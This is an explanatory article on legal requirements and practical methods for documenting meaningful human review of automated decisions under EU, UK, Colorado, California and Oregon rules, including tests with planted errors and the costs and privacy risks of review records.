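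The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

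The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), as amended in 2025, gives people extra protection against significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Article 22C lets the person affected obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These articles don't prescribe how to record what the human did. But Article 5 requires organisations to be able to show compliance with the data protection principles, so an employer that relies on human involvement should keep some evidence of it.

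Colorado's law comes closer to requiring a record of the judgment itself. It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. Someone who gets an unfavourable decision can ask for a human review. According to PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189*, the reviewer must have authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. For at least three years, companies must keep the records that demonstrate their compliance, according to the official summary in Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

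The August 2026 draft of the detailed rules, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), lists what the company must record about each human review:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and relevant training
- the times of the review
- the primary evidence available to the reviewer, including anything the consumer provided
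- the reviewer's access to the tool's intended use, limitations, inputs and principal factors
- whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output
- a written justification

Under the draft, the reviewer should, whenever feasible, be neither the person who made the original decision nor that person's subordinate. The company must also give the consumer reasons specific to the evidence, not an account of how the tool generally works. The state revised the draft before adopting the rules in November, so a company that must comply should check these provisions against the adopted text.

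Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted rules, which presume that a tool's score or ranking of a person influenced the outcome if the employer looked at it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. In the rules' example, a hiring manager who also studied work samples and interviewed each candidate can probably rebut the presumption if there is evidence of that review, but a manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot.

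Colorado's rules also set out when companies may decline a request for human review (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Staney reports that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027 and include a test of human involvement. Under this test, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules*, 2026).

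The State of Oregon's guidance for its own use of AI, *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), requires much less. It calls for a statement of what people must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. A log of individual reviews is necessary only "if deemed appropriate". In many cases, signing off a document or closing a ticket is enough. For repetitive work such as text recognition, reviewers may check only a sample.

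### Real review or only a signature

Oregon's guidance tells reviewers of low-risk outputs to verify critical facts such as names, dates and amounts, and to release only what they are willing to take responsibility for. A sign-off shows who is responsible for a mistake, but not whether that person checked anything.

The list in Colorado's draft has a similar weakness. It covers the evidence and information available to the reviewer, but not what they read. Only the written justification concerns their thinking, and the choice-blindness experiments show that people can justify a choice they never made. In a comment on the rules, summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill asked for records, made at the time, of what the decision-maker actually considered, and for specific reasons. An applicant told that an employer considered "employment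 information" has nothing to check, but one told that the file shows four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve can challenge the figure.

Colorado considered an option that would have encouraged stronger evidence. According to the law firm Ogletree, employers could have rebutted the presumption by showing that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before seeing the tool's output. The decision-maker can't have copied such a judgment from the tool, and timestamps can prove the order. The state's October draft used a different standard, but Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, notes in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that it still accepted other evidence from the time of the decision. An employer may therefore still benefit from storing the person's own judgment before they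 see the output.

Crenshaw objected that the October draft's presumption applied even to a trained reviewer who agreed with the tool for independent reasons. The objection is fair, because a good reviewer will usually agree with a good tool. The adopted text, as Staney quotes it, lets an employer point to a decision that departed from the tool's output. But the number of overrides is poor evidence of careful review, since anyone can override one recommendation in ten at random.

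A more informative test is whether reviewers override wrong recommendations more often than right ones. Suppose an employer shows a reviewer recommendations on closed cases, 62 that specialists know to be wrong and 62 that they know to be right. A reviewer who overrides 50 of the wrong ones and 5 of the right ones is exercising judgment. One who overrides 6 of each is adding nothing, even though the file will contain 12 overrides, each with a written justification. Because the cases are closed, the deliberately wrong recommendations harm no real applicant.

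Training and authority do not guarantee a real review either. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. People may also hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right. The EDPS recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it made the decisions alone.

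### Costs

Suppose a reviewer reads 200 transcripts a month at ten minutes each, which takes about 33 hours. Writing for one minute about each transcript adds 200 minutes. Rereading ten old transcripts and reading ten with planted errors adds another 200, and having a second person review 20 of the transcripts adds 200 more. Together these add ten hours, or 30%, not counting any full investigations. An employer can reduce this by keeping most records short and concentrating the checks on decisions where a mistake would be serious. The cost of legal duties is less clear. Crenshaw complained that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses.

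The records also create privacy risks. They show when reviewers work, how fast they read and how often they are wrong, and the text may include details about job applicants or borrowers. An employer can store reviewers' names separately from their verdicts, give managers only team results and delete the text on a fixed date. A well-designed hash chain can still be verified after such deletions, because the remaining entries depend only on the deleted entry's hash. But deletion also removes the reviewers' reasons, so the employer has to choose a date after the outcomes are known and legal retention periods have ended.

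Experiments on auditors' memos suggest that reviewers will also write for whoever checks their files. If an employer measures how long a transcript stays open, some reviewers will leave it open while they do something else. If the employer counts overrides, they will override recommendations that hardly matter. Measures based on planted errors and real outcomes are harder to game, because reviewers can do well on them only by finding the flaws. An employer can therefore measure performance with these, and use reviewers' written reasons only to find out why a verdict was wrong.
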